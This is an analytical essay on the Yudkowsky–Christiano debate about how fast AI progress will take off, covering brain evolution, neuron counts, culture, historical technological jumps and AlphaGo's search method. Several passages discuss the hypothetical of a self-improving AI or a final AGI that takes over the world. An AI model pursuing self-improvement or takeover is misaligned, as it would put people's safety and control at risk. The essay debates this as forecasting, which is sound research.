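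Cotra then questioned whether Yudkowsky's argument for some algorithmic innovation between dinosaurs and humans also showed that a major one happened between chimpanzees and humans. He replied that his model did not require a major innovation there "the same way". A few minutes earlier, he had said that natural selection is smooth enough that 95% of what set hominids apart from dinosaurs should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He still expected many changes to brain circuitry after the split, and considered this a strong part of his model, but less certain than the claim about dinosaurs.

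Christiano was willing to accept a change after the split between chimpanzees and humans as large as the one between transformers and the older text networks called LSTMs, provided there had been ten such changes earlier. Yudkowsky asked about 27 changes after the split and 243 before it. Christiano said "sure", though he did not think 27 changes that large were plausible. Yudkowsky said he was confused again about where they disagreed.

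### Counting neurons

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman tried to estimate how much less an elephant benefits from intelligence than a person does. Among people, he said, the correlation between IQ and performance is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but about 0.2 for simple manual work. If it were only 0.05 or 0.1 for an animal that has no hands and eats grass all day, an elephant would benefit from intelligence perhaps four to ten times less than a person.

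But an elephant weighs about forty times as much as a person. Energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of body weight, and 40^0.75 is about 16, so an elephant uses about 16 times as much energy. A human-sized brain would therefore take up a sixteenth as large a share of an elephant's energy as of a person's. On these figures, this share falls by more than the benefit does, so elephants should still have evolved such brains. Shulman acknowledged that he had once shared Yudkowsky's worry and that the explanations he had looked into were "not fully satisfying".

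He had more success with the brain tissue itself. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving a brain into a soup of cell nuclei and counting a sample. She and her colleagues found that the mass of the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain, which does much of the planning and reasoning) rises with about the 1.7th power of its neuron count in rodents, but in direct proportion in primates. Ten times as many cortical neurons therefore require ten times the cortex in a primate and fifty times in a rodent. Birds pack their neurons more tightly still. These are approximate counts from her group and its collaborators:

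| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex, or its equivalent in birds |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |

The elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Shulman suggested that these neurons control the trunk. The elephant has slightly fewer cortical neurons than the chimpanzee, so its lack of advanced technology doesn't count against Christiano's view. The human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, which is roughly what Herculano-Houzel would expect of a primate with a brain as large as a human's.

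Whales are harder to explain by neuron count. A Danish-led group estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel has disputed such high figures, but if they are roughly right, having many cortical neurons is not enough for general intelligence. Christiano had claimed only that cortical neurons account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which are closely related.

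Yudkowsky also said that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had grown twice as fast as the rest of the brain. This would suggest a redesign rather than just enlargement. But in 2016 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Other researchers draw the region's boundaries differently and find that the human prefrontal cortex is unusually large, so the question remains open.

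Genetic research has found some changes in humans that enlarge the brain and others that alter its wiring. A gene called ARHGAP11B, which humans have and chimpanzees lack, makes the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply. When researchers in Germany and Japan put it into marmoset fetuses in 2020, the monkeys' cortex grew larger and began to fold. In 2025 Debra Silver's group at Duke University gave mice the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls a growth gene, and their brains grew about 6.5% larger. These findings fit Christiano's view, since a small genetic change produced more of the same tissue. But another human-specific gene, SRGAP2C, changes the wiring by making synapses mature more slowly and become more numerous. Nobody has yet worked out how much each kind of change contributed to human intelligence.

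### Four standard deviations

Christiano had another reason to think brain size matters to intelligence. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and he extrapolated that relationship down to chimpanzees. The result was about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of around 40. He had expected chimpanzees to be obviously much less intelligent than that, but the estimate seemed to him about right after some allowance for human adaptations to culture.

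He didn't show his calculation, but the figure is easy to reproduce. Human brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10%. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one, which puts it about 11 standard deviations below the human mean on a logarithmic scale (ln(3)/0.1). Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the tests. Multiplying 11 by 0.35, the midpoint of that range, gives about 3.9.

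This extrapolates far beyond any data, since nobody has a healthy brain 11 standard deviations below average. Shulman also cited a genetic correlation of only 0.24, which would give 2.6 standard deviations and an IQ of about 60. He noted that brain volume accounts for only a minority of the genetic influence on ability. The rest might include harmful mutations, length of childhood, and how much attention a person gives to abstract things.

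Yudkowsky objected to the comparison because a person with an IQ of 40 in a modern society has usually suffered some damage. Enough damage puts a human in a coma, he argued, and a coma patient would not compete with any primate. Christiano agreed with the general point but said he probably just had more respect for chimpanzees. Yudkowsky said he respected them too, but that what humans do "is not just scaled-up chimpstuff!" At this point neither had a way to measure what they were arguing about.

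### Culture as a rival explanation

On 4 October, Ngo told Yudkowsky that he had once found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling. He lost confidence in it after looking at the details, because part of the human takeoff seemed to have come from a sharp cultural shift, with people building on earlier discoveries. Tallinn had summarized the disagreement in similar terms a few days before. In his summary, catastrophists think that evolution happened to produce a core of general reasoning, while gradualists think that brains crossed a threshold for accumulating culture, which then made spaceships possible.

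The dates suggest that culture explains most of the human impact. People with brains about as large as modern ones lived some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and steam power is three centuries old. Yudkowsky accepted that inventions explained this part of the impact. But that makes humans' ability to build spaceships a poor measure of how much their brains differ from those of chimpanzees.

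In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. This fits the idea that humans evolved to specialise in social learning, though their other advantages may not have developed by that age.

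More recent experiments make culture look less unique to humans. In a study published in 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia with a puzzle box for three months, and none of them solved it. The researchers then trained one animal in each group, and over the next two months 14 others learned to solve it. In another experiment published that year, bumblebees did something comparable with a two-step puzzle. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman have since argued that other species do accumulate culture, and that human culture stands out because it is open-ended, meaning that it can always be added to. Their argument doesn't explain what allows this open-endedness, which is presumably something in the human brain.

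A commenter on the debate asked why general reasoning and cumulative culture, if they are different things, appeared in the same species at about the same time. One possible answer is that each made the other worth having. Individual scientists and inventors also sometimes get a long way by their own reasoning, which would be surprising if humans were only good at copying.

Christiano cited culture to argue that the human takeoff had been gradual on its own terms. Yudkowsky claimed that a gradualist would have dismissed brains five million and one million years ago. Even 20,000 years ago, the gradualist would have said that these creatures could eat only what their niche offered and that their hand axes did not compare to wasp stings. Christiano thought things already looked strange by then, because brains had been growing fast for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for hundreds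 of thousands. In his view, someone extending those trends would have expected something enormous within tens of thousands of years.

He also guessed at why the human takeoff took as long as it did. He thought humans were clever enough to FOOM over a few hundred thousand years, which is about how long evolution needed to improve their minds noticeably. If they had been much slower, a cleverer successor species would have overtaken them before they finished. A much faster takeoff could have happened only if earlier, less clever hominids had failed to take off when they could have. Yudkowsky had asked on the first night when hominid intelligence was as fast as evolution, and nobody can give a date. But the argument requires only a rough match, and it gives gradualists a reason to expect the changeover to happen at about the old speed.

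### Cheetahs and profitable robots

In the autumn, Yudkowsky returned to evolution and suggested that he and Christiano might do better to disagree about the past. He said that human evolution looked, on the surface, like one corporation winning the entire race with no competitors. Christiano preferred to say that there were "competitors who were tens of millions of years behind". He agreed that the winner had taken more than he expected any AI project to take, but he thought evolution was a poor guide to business, where people can pool money and hire one another.

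Yudkowsky then described a mysterious product, G, that brains make. A small amount of G does little for its owner, and it takes a very large amount to outrun a cheetah by building a car. He imagined that the cheetahs had an investor who, unlike natural selection, could copy successful competitors. For almost all of human history, this investor would envy falcons and ignore humans, who are poor sprinters. By the time humans were worth copying, it would be almost too late to catch up. Similarly, AI companies might invest in whatever makes profitable robots, while the line of research that leads to general intelligence remains unprofitable and obscure until very late.

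The story is a response to the claim that human foresight is enough to make progress smooth. An investor who follows returns can miss the important thing until it produces some. Christiano accepted most of the steps and set out the analogy as a sequence of AIs from AGI(1) to AGI(n), the last of which takes over the world. Yudkowsky observed that in the human case, the ability to build better robots would arrive an hour before the ability to take over, though he did not offer this as his median forecast for AI.

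Christiano replied that the story left out what he cared about, which was when AI could replace the people who design robots, not when it would make a good robot. Cheetahs have no designers to replace. He expected a mediocre general AI to be spectacularly valuable for research years before a great one existed, and so to attract enormous investment. Yudkowsky said that an AI that replaces human designers sounded to him like the end of the world, or shortly after it. The cheetah story cannot settle this disagreement, because no animal before humans tried to improve brains.

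They also disagreed about whether a human brain would be useful to a cheetah or an elephant. Christiano believed it would, and that a person in an elephant's body would, with some practice, beat an elephant without using any tools. He admitted that he was a little scared to ask zoologists about this. Yudkowsky thought the claim strange and wondered whether it was a crux. If Christiano is right, a general brain is useful early and in many ways, and the investor has no excuse for overlooking this.

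### Differences between people

Yudkowsky also argued from how much individual people differ. On 28 September he asked why Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, could not find a successor with 90% of his taste, despite having practically unlimited money to offer. A successful founder had told Yudkowsky that he would gladly pay $100 million for someone who could do 80% of his job. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing essays to produce more people like himself, on the theory that among billions of people there must be many who were nearly like him already. He considered the project largely a failure. Since even humans, who share one basic design, so rarely have close equals in ability, he saw little reason to expect that a leading AI project would have any.

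Shulman thought that ordinary statistics explained it. Abilities follow roughly bell-shaped curves, and very few people are far out on several of them at once. Suppose a job requires three unrelated qualities, each at a level that one person in a thousand reaches. Only about eight of the world's eight billion people would qualify, and if the job required a fourth such quality, probably nobody would. Large markets then magnify small differences, because a slightly better chief executive is worth far more at a huge company.

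The explanation weakens the comparison with AI projects, because projects can copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, whereas people cannot acquire each other's talents in this way. Christiano saw no connection between the two subjects to begin with, and expected both technologies and people to follow their own past patterns. Yudkowsky complained that he could not see what rule determined where gradualism applied, and suspected that the rule involved looking at the outcome first. Still, Shulman's approach led him to predict that leaders in technology would be a few months to a few years ahead of their followers.

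Ngo argued against Yudkowsky using differences in intelligence between humans. A person at the 10th percentile of intelligence presumably has the core of general intelligence, if there is one. Ngo expected AI without the core to do science better than such a person could. It would then be odd for that AI to get stuck before reaching Einstein's level, since Einstein's brain was nearly the same as that person's. Yudkowsky replied that AI without the core would probably get stuck below both of them. Ngo was pleased to have found a strong prediction.

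Ngo then asked how much slower science would be if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky said that such a civilisation might never build AGI. Ngo thought it a suspicious coincidence that humans would be so close to the minimum intelligence needed. Yudkowsky replied that this was to be expected, because if less intelligence were enough, an earlier, less intelligent species would already be having this conversation. That reasoning is sound for whatever ability was the last obstacle, but Ngo doubted that scientific ability was that obstacle. He thought humans were only just clever enough for civilisation, and that better ploughs had come from tinkering rather than science.

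Yudkowsky moved slightly towards gradualism on this point. Since 2013 he had seen papers suggesting that humans had evolved quickly over the last few thousand years, and he no longer ruled out real changes in cognition during that time. Such changes would make the gap in cognitive ability between early farmers and the mathematician John von Neumann wider than he had thought, so AI would have further to go between them.

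### From brains to engineered systems

The human case proves that general intelligence is possible, and that it can run on about 20 watts with a genome that fits on a compact disc. Nobody in the logs disputed this. It is much weaker evidence about the order in which engineers will discover things. On 22 September, Cotra asked Yudkowsky why he expected the decisive discovery was still to come. If the innovation that let primate brains scale up came long before humans, its counterpart in AI might be the neural networks of the 1960s or the backpropagation training method of the 1980s. That would lead naturally to Christiano's forecast that the big ideas arrive while the systems are still stupid, and that the remaining progress comes from a long period of enlargement and routine improvement.

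A commenter disputed her reading of the concession. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky thought that primate brains still did not scale very well, and that one or more further discoveries during hominid evolution supplied the core. This interpretation fits what he said about changes to brain circuitry, but it makes the claim about a late core depend on events after the split from chimpanzees, a period for which he had admitted his evidence was weaker.

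Pope went further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* and rejected the analogy altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden spread of AI ability across many domains. An animal learns far more in its lifetime than its genes can carry, and for most of history nearly all of that knowledge was lost when the animal died. Culture removed this bottleneck, and knowledge began to accumulate. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, since gradient descent writes what a model learns directly into its parameters, and anyone with the file can copy them.

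*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that our ancestors may already have had ways around the genetic bottleneck and used them as far as was worthwhile. Something else then changed, possibly that ideas began to spread to more than one new brain on average, making culture a second evolutionary process running on many brains at once. This has the same form as the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. If this is right, humans did cross a real threshold, but it was a property of a population of brains rather than of a mechanism inside a single brain. Large numbers of AI systems that learn from one another might cross a similar one.

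Ngo expected fewer such thresholds with AI because people would do whatever it could not yet do, which would smooth its progress. Early humans, he argued, had no cleverer species to learn from, so they made little progress until they could manage culture on their own. Yudkowsky thought that the history of AI would turn out to have odd thresholds of its own, which seemed unlikely only because nobody yet knew the details.

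He also listed ways in which AI could move faster than hominids did. Human brains cannot merge or grow to a hundred times their size, but an AI's owners can buy more chips. Ngo objected in 2021 that it was hard to make a finished neural network use more computation. This is no longer true, because since late 2024 developers have routinely let language models work on a problem for longer to get a better answer. A company with enough hardware can increase a model's thinking this way in an afternoon, without waiting for a mutation as hominids had to.

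## The atomic pile, the Wright Flyer and other inventions

Both men thought the history of technology supported their view. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on 20 and 21 September, Christiano said that he expected AI to be like early computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels, genome sequencing "or basically anything else", and that Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. He added that Yudkowsky would probably say it was the slow-takeoff forecast that depended on an odd choice of examples.

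On the first night, Yudkowsky had issued a challenge to name inventions whose precursors had 95% of the ideas and at least 10% of the impact. He said he had trouble thinking of a clear one. To support his own view, he cited the atomic pile, the Wright Flyer, the atomic bomb, Bitcoin and Amazon.

### Criticality

An atomic pile is a stack of uranium and graphite in which neutrons split uranium nuclei, releasing more neutrons. Suppose it starts with 1,000 neutrons. If k, the average number of new neutrons per old one, is 0.999, the reaction has died out after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, there are about 22 million neutrons by then and the number is still growing. Yudkowsky used this difference to argue against Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it.

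On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team brought a pile past k = 1 for the first time, reaching about 1.0006. Its power doubled roughly every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down at half a watt. The power grew this slowly because a little under 1% of the neutrons from fission come out seconds late, and a pile that is only just critical needs them to sustain the chain reaction. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the power would have doubled about once a second.

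An earlier pile at Columbia University had reached a k of only 0.87. In Chicago, Fermi's team counted neutrons as the stack grew and worked out in advance which layer would make it critical. So the threshold was sharp but predictable, and the first pile to cross it produced very little power.

For AI to behave like the pile, its contributions to AI research would have to lead to further contributions at least as large, and each round would have to be short. The length of a round matters because k measures only the growth from one round to the next. If a round takes a year, a k of 1.001 means a doubling every 693 years, while a k of 2 means a doubling every year, which is about the pace Christiano expected when AI's output caught up with people's.

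Human researchers also complicate the comparison, because they keep supplying ideas whether or not AI does, like a steady source of neutrons inside a pile. With such a source and k below one, the pile settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the source supplies, which is 10 times at k = 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. If AI's k crept up through those values over several years, research would speed up enormously before AI could sustain its own progress, and everyone would notice. If k went from 0.3 to 1.5 in one step, there would be very little to notice beforehand. Both paths cross the same threshold, so knowing that a threshold exists isn't enough to predict which one AI will follow.

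One reader of the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano pointed out another difference. In a pile, the fissile material sets k, and the number of neutrons can grow rapidly without changing it. An AI that redesigns itself would change its own k, which would rise if each improvement made the next one easier and fall if the easy improvements ran out.

### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky granted that the Wright brothers had built prototypes, but correctly said that these were not machines that flew 80% slower. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glider flights in the 1890s, Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model for over half a mile in 1896, and the Wrights' own 1902 glider could turn under a pilot's control. Each of these aircraft did part of what the Wright Flyer did, but none carried a person under power.

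The example is flawed because the Flyer had hardly any impact either. Its best flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. It took the brothers until 1905 to build an aeroplane that could stay up for half an hour, and the US Army didn't buy one until 1909. Christiano commented that the Flyer had to get much better before it was important, and that this was closely connected with why so few people were working on it.

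Bensinger asked whether the Wright brothers had known a secret. He could imagine Christiano saying that they had not, because plenty of people could see roughly how to build an aeroplane and could also see that it wouldn't make them rich. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano would agree that they had known one, but only because the industry was tiny and the invention nearly worthless at first. Christiano answered, in the log of Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, that they "knew a bit of stuff", but that it generally takes a lot of stuff to make something valuable.

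I would give the Wrights more credit than that, if the choice were only about knowledge.

The War Department had given Langley $50,000 for a full-sized machine, which fell into the Potomac nine days before the Flyer flew. The Wrights spent about $1,000. They had built a wind tunnel, found that the published figures for lift were unreliable, and worked out how to control an aircraft in flight. So they knew things that a much better-funded rival did not, but that knowledge wasn't worth much until other people had put years of work into it.

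Soares noticed that the two sides could accept the same history and still disagree about where AI stands in it. In the Eliezerverse, nobody has built AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer yet. In the Paulverse, it was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and everything since has been like the slow progress from the first flight to airlines.

Even then, the first AGI might be as feeble as the Flyer was. Yudkowsky answered that it might start with advantages that primates lacked when they began to think deeply, such as coding as well as Codex or being connected to a superhuman Go player. This is a good reason to doubt that the first AGI must be weak at everything, though it also means that earlier systems were already doing a lot.

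### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are the best example for Yudkowsky's view. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) compares the power of explosives with that of the same weight of TNT. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), which Grace was summarising, puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

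When the atomic bomb was built, no other bomb was 90% as powerful. The largest conventional bomb of the war, the British Grand Slam, had the force of about 6.5 tons of TNT, while the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons. An atomic bomb with too little uranium would barely have exploded.

Armies also care about destruction per dollar, not just power for a given weight. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in destruction per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak. American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiaries on a single night in March 1945, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. Christiano thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars more would have made the bomb a significant improvement for the money, "but not totally insane". He considered nuclear weapons the "outer limit" of what looked plausible, a case where someone could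 spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage.

He also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons, and that it took a large fraction of that country's effort. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project for a couple of percent of the total. The project cost about $2 billion at the time (Grace gives $23 billion in 2018 dollars), and American industry produced some $180 billion worth of munitions during the war, so the project's share of American spending was nearer 1%.

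This correction weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. If 1% of a country's munitions spending can buy a weapon thousands of times more powerful than any before it, then a decisive project can be a very small part of a huge industry.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would also dismiss the atomic bomb. He said it arguably hadn't changed the outcome of the war, and that the Americans had bluffed Japan into thinking they could drop one every week. This was less of a bluff than he supposed, since American planners expected to have three or more bombs a month from September. He argued that someone could surely find a graph on which nuclear weapons look like ordinary progress, especially by dividing total destruction by the industry's total spending.

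Commenters on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* had a similar disagreement. One thought the physics of a supercritical mass didn't fully explain the bomb's suddenness, because scaling up the production of uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work. Another replied that people find such patterns by choosing the period and the measure to fit their story. The need to scale up production explains why the bomb took years and could not have come out of a small laboratory, but not why the first one was so powerful.

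### Bitcoin and Amazon

Yudkowsky asked for an example of an earlier cryptocurrency with a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions and all but one of the ideas of its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. He has a point about the ideas. Hashcash (1997) had the computational puzzles and Wei Dai's "b-money" proposal (1998) had much of the overall scheme, but neither became a working currency.

Bitcoin was a bad example for Yudkowsky to pick if the test is how much business an earlier digital currency did. A company called e-gold, which let customers transfer claims on gold online, handled around $2 billion a year in the mid-2000s. Bitcoin started in January 2009, and in May 2010 someone paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Its total value took about twelve years to reach $1 trillion. Yudkowsky knew about e-gold, but he argued that because the authorities had shut it down, a version 10% better would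 have been no use and somebody had to invent Bitcoin. That is a reasonable argument about regulation, but Bitcoin still didn't have large effects as soon as it worked.

Amazon's history shows that one company can end up with nearly all the gains, which matters a good deal if you are worried about who will control AI. Book Stacks Unlimited was selling books online in 1992, three years before Amazon opened, but it never came close to a tenth of Amazon's value. Amazon is a weaker example of sudden change. It was worth less than half a billion dollars when it went public in 1997 and about $1.7 trillion in 2021, but online shopping spread over decades.

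Yudkowsky partly conceded that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their crowning technology, even where no single company was 90% of Amazon, but he didn't think this would save anyone.

### Innovations, industries and secrets

Christiano agreed that their disagreement was something like "innovation" versus "industry". Innovations start small. If one proves valuable, people invest heavily in it and use up the easy improvements, after which progress comes from many modest gains and is fairly predictable overall. He thought deep learning was already a "stereotypical" industry in 2021, with fewer big surprises each year and a roadmap that more and more people could see. Yudkowsky said he hadn't imagined there was a roadmap to AGI, and asked whether Christiano had one that put it thirty years away.

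Christiano based this on his belief that it generally takes a lot of work to get anything done, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology, and on a slightly less firm belief that bigger returns attract more people. Yudkowsky accepted that things often take a lot of work, but said that the conclusion also requires several parties to invest $10 billion before anyone invests $100 billion, and requires the $10 billion to buy a lot of benefit. In his experience a project might take 20 or even 200 people, but core research often doesn't scale well past 50.

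He also thought Christiano was looking at the wrong measure of investment. The Wrights' budget was tiny compared with the world's spending on transportation, and the budget for the first atomic pile was tiny compared with all military research spending. He wrote that advances very often come where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". In his view, even with a trillion dollars in AI research, the decisive prototype could still come from outside the heavily funded work.

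Thiel argues that people who don't believe in "secrets" won't look for them, and that innovation slowed when rich countries lost this belief. Yudkowsky accepted that chipmaking advances by many small improvements that everyone expects. But even there, he said, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was ahead of its competitors, as Intel had been before it. He could imagine people reaching AGI by continuing in the direction everyone was already rushing, but that sounded to him less like the history he knew, in which somebody usually has to change direction a little.

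A reader objected that slow takeoff is compatible with a world that still has secrets. It rules out one big secret that unlocks both 30% annual growth and the power to harness a whole star. Many secrets worth a billion dollars each, found by different people, would be consistent with Christiano's view. The objection seems right, and it means the two sides disagree about the size of the largest secret left.

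Karnofsky noted that Thiel, though a very successful investor, had backed many physical technology start-ups with grand plans, and he didn't think any had come close to achieving them. SpaceX, which Thiel's fund backed in 2008, is hard to classify because it has made reaching orbit much cheaper but hasn't settled Mars. Karnofsky worried that if he gave Yudkowsky's kind of jump more than a 5% chance, he would have to do the same for the plans of any number of founders with a plausible story.

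### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in past technological progress. Its researchers collected inventions that seemed likely to have caused one, found measures with enough data, and calculated how many years earlier each new record came than it would have at the old rate of progress. Suppose a measure stands at 600, has been rising by two a year, and reaches 800 five years later. It has made a hundred years' progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was at least a hundred years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously didn't belong to it.

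They examined 38 trends, and 12 of them (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced all of these:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
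| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

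Yudkowsky could say that a third of the trends is a lot for something Christiano finds so implausible. But the researchers picked trends they expected to jump, and they warn that 32% is at best an upper bound. In a separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as he supposed for comparison, the rate would be 8%.

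Christiano could reply that some of the inventions that jumped ahead of the trend worked poorly or lost money. Grace reports that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently never filled its holds, and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, but it could barely hit a target smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and lasted about a month. Progress was usually steadier where many people were paying for improvement. AI Impacts found that telecommunications capacity never jumped ten or more years ahead of the trend between 1840 and 2015. Airspeed records made only one such jump between 1903 and 1976, when a British jet set a record 19 years ahead of the trend.

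Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress, though, makes them easier to find in slow-moving fields than in fast ones, which weakens the survey as evidence against Yudkowsky. The record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13, so almost any large stone building would have counted as millennia of progress. If a quantity doubles every year, a hundred-year jump multiplies it by about 10³⁰. AI moves fast, so a jump of five years could settle the argument in Yudkowsky's favour and still be too small for the survey to count.

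Grace's account of the 1919 flight is more useful to both of them than the totals. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since the Flyer, which flew at about 30 miles an hour, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so gradual gains in speed and range produced a sudden jump in the speed of crossing. She thinks that anyone watching rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the missile jump in the same way. To do this for AI, you would need to know which ability corresponds to range.

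Yudkowsky complained that people find the right trend only afterwards. "Trend lines permit anything", he said, because you can always look back and draw one that leads to what happened. The *Great Eastern* supports his point. It was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier ships better. Christiano replied that the graph he had cited for Go programs dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

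Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to settle the matter by looking at a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated the price of computing. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for a humanlike mind before 2010, and an ordinary $1,000 machine to have enough by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed prediction of AI by about 2010. Christiano read it as a prediction for around 2030, and an unusually good one for its time. Looking up the passage didn't help, because Moravec's graph of computing power had been about right and they disagreed about what he had meant to conclude from it.

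Bensinger doubted that any of this history was relevant. Suppose an alien had told you in 1800 that entirely new physics would let people build bombs that destroy cities. To guess how powerful the bombs would be, he said, you should think about physics, and the sizes of past boats and buildings would be almost no help. Shah preferred to start with a probability based on the historical record, perhaps 5% for an extreme jump, and to revise it a lot if he learned that new physics was involved. He saw nothing comparable to new physics in AI, since he didn't see why the human brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network. Ngo added that history can at least show that great leaps of insight are rare, which makes it more likely that AGI will be reached without one. Bensinger allowed that AGI might turn out to be mostly a bigger version of GPT-3, but he wanted that conclusion to be based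 on facts about computer science and human cognition, not on the fact that inventions like the steam engine hadn't taken over the world.

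## AlphaGo and its successors

Yudkowsky's favourite example from AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. On the first night, Christiano told him that he was "significantly overestimating" the size of the jump. Go programs have had ratings for decades, so anyone can test this by working out how far ahead of the trend DeepMind was. Christiano did so on 21 September, and his estimate doubled in the process.

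### How the programs choose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program that checks every reply can't look far ahead. It is also hard to tell who is winning. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea, but nobody had found anything as simple for Go.

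AlphaGo addressed these problems with two neural networks. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few promising ones. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the program doesn't have to play the game to the end. DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. The policy network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned by predicting the winners of these self-play games.

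During a game, AlphaGo used both networks in a tree search:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of play through the moves it has already explored. At each point it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average result of that move so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has tried it.
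2. When it reaches a new position, it estimates who will win. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, crude playout to the end of the game.
3. It adds this estimate to the averages for every move along the line.
4. After many thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The bonus for a move shrinks each time the program tries it, so the search starts with moves that look good at first and shifts towards moves that work out well. AlphaGo used this method to beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016.

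AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without any human games. It used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it began by playing at random against itself. For each move it ran a search, which usually found a better move than the network's initial choice. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the eventual winner, so the next search started from a better network. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

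AlphaZero followed two months later, using almost the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Given only the rules, it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of DeepMind's chips. MuZero (2019) did not need to be given the rules. It learned to predict the consequences of its own moves, so it could also play Atari video games.

The participants used these names loosely. Christiano linked to the AlphaGo Zero paper for his calculation about "AlphaZero", so the calculation is about a program that plays only Go.

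### Christiano's calculation

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns game results into ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). This is 50% for equally rated players, 76% for a lead of 200 points, and 91% for a lead of 400. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to other players linked to it through games.

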